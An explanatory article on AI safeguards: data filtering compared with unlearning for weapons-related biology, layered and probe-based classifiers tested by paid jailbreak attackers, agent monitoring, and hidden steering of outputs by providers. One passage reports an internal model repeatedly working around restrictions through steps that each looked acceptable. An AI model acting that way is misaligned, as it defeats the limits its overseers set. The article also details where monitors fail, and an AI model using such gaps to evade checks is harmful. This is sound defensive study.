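1. The program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. It keeps every document with fewer than two of these terms, which is about 91% of the total.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that it rates as too risky.

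The strong version skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents in that phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The unlearning method was circuit breaking, which trains LoRA updates to keep the activations on harmless text unchanged and to turn those on dangerous text at right angles to the original ones. The tests also included a version that trains against deliberate disturbances of the activations.

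The test questions covered biology related to weapons but were not dangerous themselves. A model could have scored 46% on the original four-option test by always picking the longest option, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. Before anyone tampered with the models, unlearning worked slightly better on the multiple-choice version, while filtering worked slightly better on the other version, where filtered models scored no better than chance. Both methods had only minor effects on general abilities.

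Further training separated the two approaches.

| Test | Unlearning | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | Quickly stopped working | No change |
| Further training on the missing subject | Gave way much sooner | Still resistant after 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens |
| A passage in the prompt contains the answer | Impaired the model's use of it | Model used it |

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering has a more than tenfold advantage in withstanding further training. A likely reason is that unlearning mostly blocks access to knowledge that remains in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from scratch. The test ended at 10,000 steps, which isn't a proven limit. It used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, so a well-funded group could probably train on more.

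The last row of the table shows filtering's main weakness, which is that a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. Combining the two approaches gave the broadest protection, but no combination withstood every attack. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of filtering's weakness by giving trusted researchers a database of the missing material and withholding it from everyone else.

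O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false biology, hoping that false information would be harder to overwrite than missing information would be to fill in. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores, perhaps by teaching them patterns that helped with guessing.

Only the developer can filter training data, because this has to happen before pretraining. Correcting a mistake in the filter requires retraining the model. The evidence on filtering comes from fairly small models without instruction tuning. Filtering also seems better suited to removing specialised facts than to preventing behaviour such as deceit, which a model could learn from many ordinary stories.

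### Several layers in one service

Developers of leading models use controls at more than one level. In September 2026, OpenAI said it protects against cyber abuse with trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse. With GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that read the model's activations. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections for that reason.

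Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate language models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. They are trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what to allow. They raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

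Checking inputs and outputs separately left a gap, because an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore use one classifier that reads both. To save computation, a linear probe on the main model's activations first screens every exchange while the model writes. If its score is high enough, the program calls the larger classifier and combines the two logits:

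$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe takes little extra compute because the main model has already computed the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe only reads activations, so it avoids the difficulty of changing behaviour through them, which limits steering.

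Paid participants attacked four systems with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The second column compares each system's compute use with the first system's.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk attacks | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
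| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large, although newer models and better software account for part of it. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computation as the model it protects. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

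Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals relative to the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the first row of the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

The gain in safety is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no safer than the single classifier in the second row, there would be about a 48% chance of seeing at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 independent attempts. No participant found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. No participant found one against the third system either, but experts outside the paid programme later found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

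All these classifiers run on the company's servers. If someone stole or published the weights, the only safeguards left in them would be the trained refusals and any effects of data filtering.

### Harmless tokens, harmful sequences

Controls that look at one token at a time are less effective on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Suppose a restaurant's agent may read the booking system and send emails. It looks up next week's guests, copies their phone numbers into a table and emails the table to a supplier who asked for "the list". Each word and each action is ordinary, but together the actions harm the guests by giving their phone numbers to the supplier. No mask or push on the next token can specify that combined effect.

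Approving actions one by one has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. When it met a restriction, it sometimes kept trying to get around it through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

OpenAI then trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence seems to be getting round a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model didn't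 always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so the evidence is limited.

False alarms are also more likely in long sessions. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand, a session of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce the interruptions.

Monitoring can start from tokens, but tokens alone aren't enough. In August 2026, OpenAI described a system in which activation classifiers run at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough to stop a long intrusion, but not to prevent an action that takes seconds.

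### Steering that users can't see

The company that serves a model can use the same tools for purposes other than safety. It could raise the probability of a sponsor's product in every recommendation, or of one side's arguments on a political question. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) argues that users would find this hard to detect and harder to trace to its source. Camargo, a consultant, offers no evidence that any major provider does it. But it is technically possible, since some providers already change token probabilities at scale to watermark text.

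The argument rests on a short proof. Let $P$ be the model's next-token distribution and $Q$ any distribution that the company would like to serve, provided that $Q$ uses only tokens that $P$ allows. The company adds $\ln(Q/P)$ to each logit, and the result is

$$P(w)\, e^{\ln (Q(w)/P(w))} = Q(w).$$

A different model trained to produce $Q$ directly would give exactly the same output. In the soup example, a customer who sees "cold" 59% of the time can't tell whether the company added 1.5 to that word's logit or trained the model to prefer cold soup. Hidden instructions and activation steering could have a similar effect.

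Detecting a bias is easier than finding its cause, but it still takes many answers, so a customer who asks one question would not notice it. An auditor could ask an assistant to compare brand A with brand B, then B with A, and repeat both questions in different words. If a neutral assistant would recommend each brand half the time, the auditor needs about 780 independent answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level.

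Even if an audit clearly shows that a model favours a brand, the bias could come from the training data rather than from steering, since text on the web may favour the same brand. An auditor with the original weights or the token probabilities could narrow down the cause. The audit would also need a date, because the company can change its steering without renaming the model.

Disclosure would therefore have to cover the whole system that produces the answers. Camargo proposes running it inside protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is executing. The hardware would sign a record such as

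$$R = \mathrm{Sign}_K\big(H(\theta),\, H(\mathcal{I}),\, H(\mathcal{S}),\, H(C),\, t\big)$$

where $H$ produces a short digital fingerprint, and the fingerprints cover the weights $\theta$, the steering rules $\mathcal{I}$, the sampling settings $\mathcal{S}$ and the program code $C$ at time $t$. A fuller version would include hidden instructions and retrieved documents. If the company changed any of these parts after an audit, the fingerprint would change too, without revealing trade secrets to the public.

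A fingerprint shows that the declared rules ran, but not what they do or whether they are fair. Independent auditors would have to read the rules, and a tamper-evident log would have to record every change. For paid influence, Camargo suggests a simpler principle from advertising, that users should be able to tell a sponsored recommendation from an ordinary one. Labelling is much harder when payment has only made a brand's name a little more likely in every sentence than when the advertisement is separate from the text.
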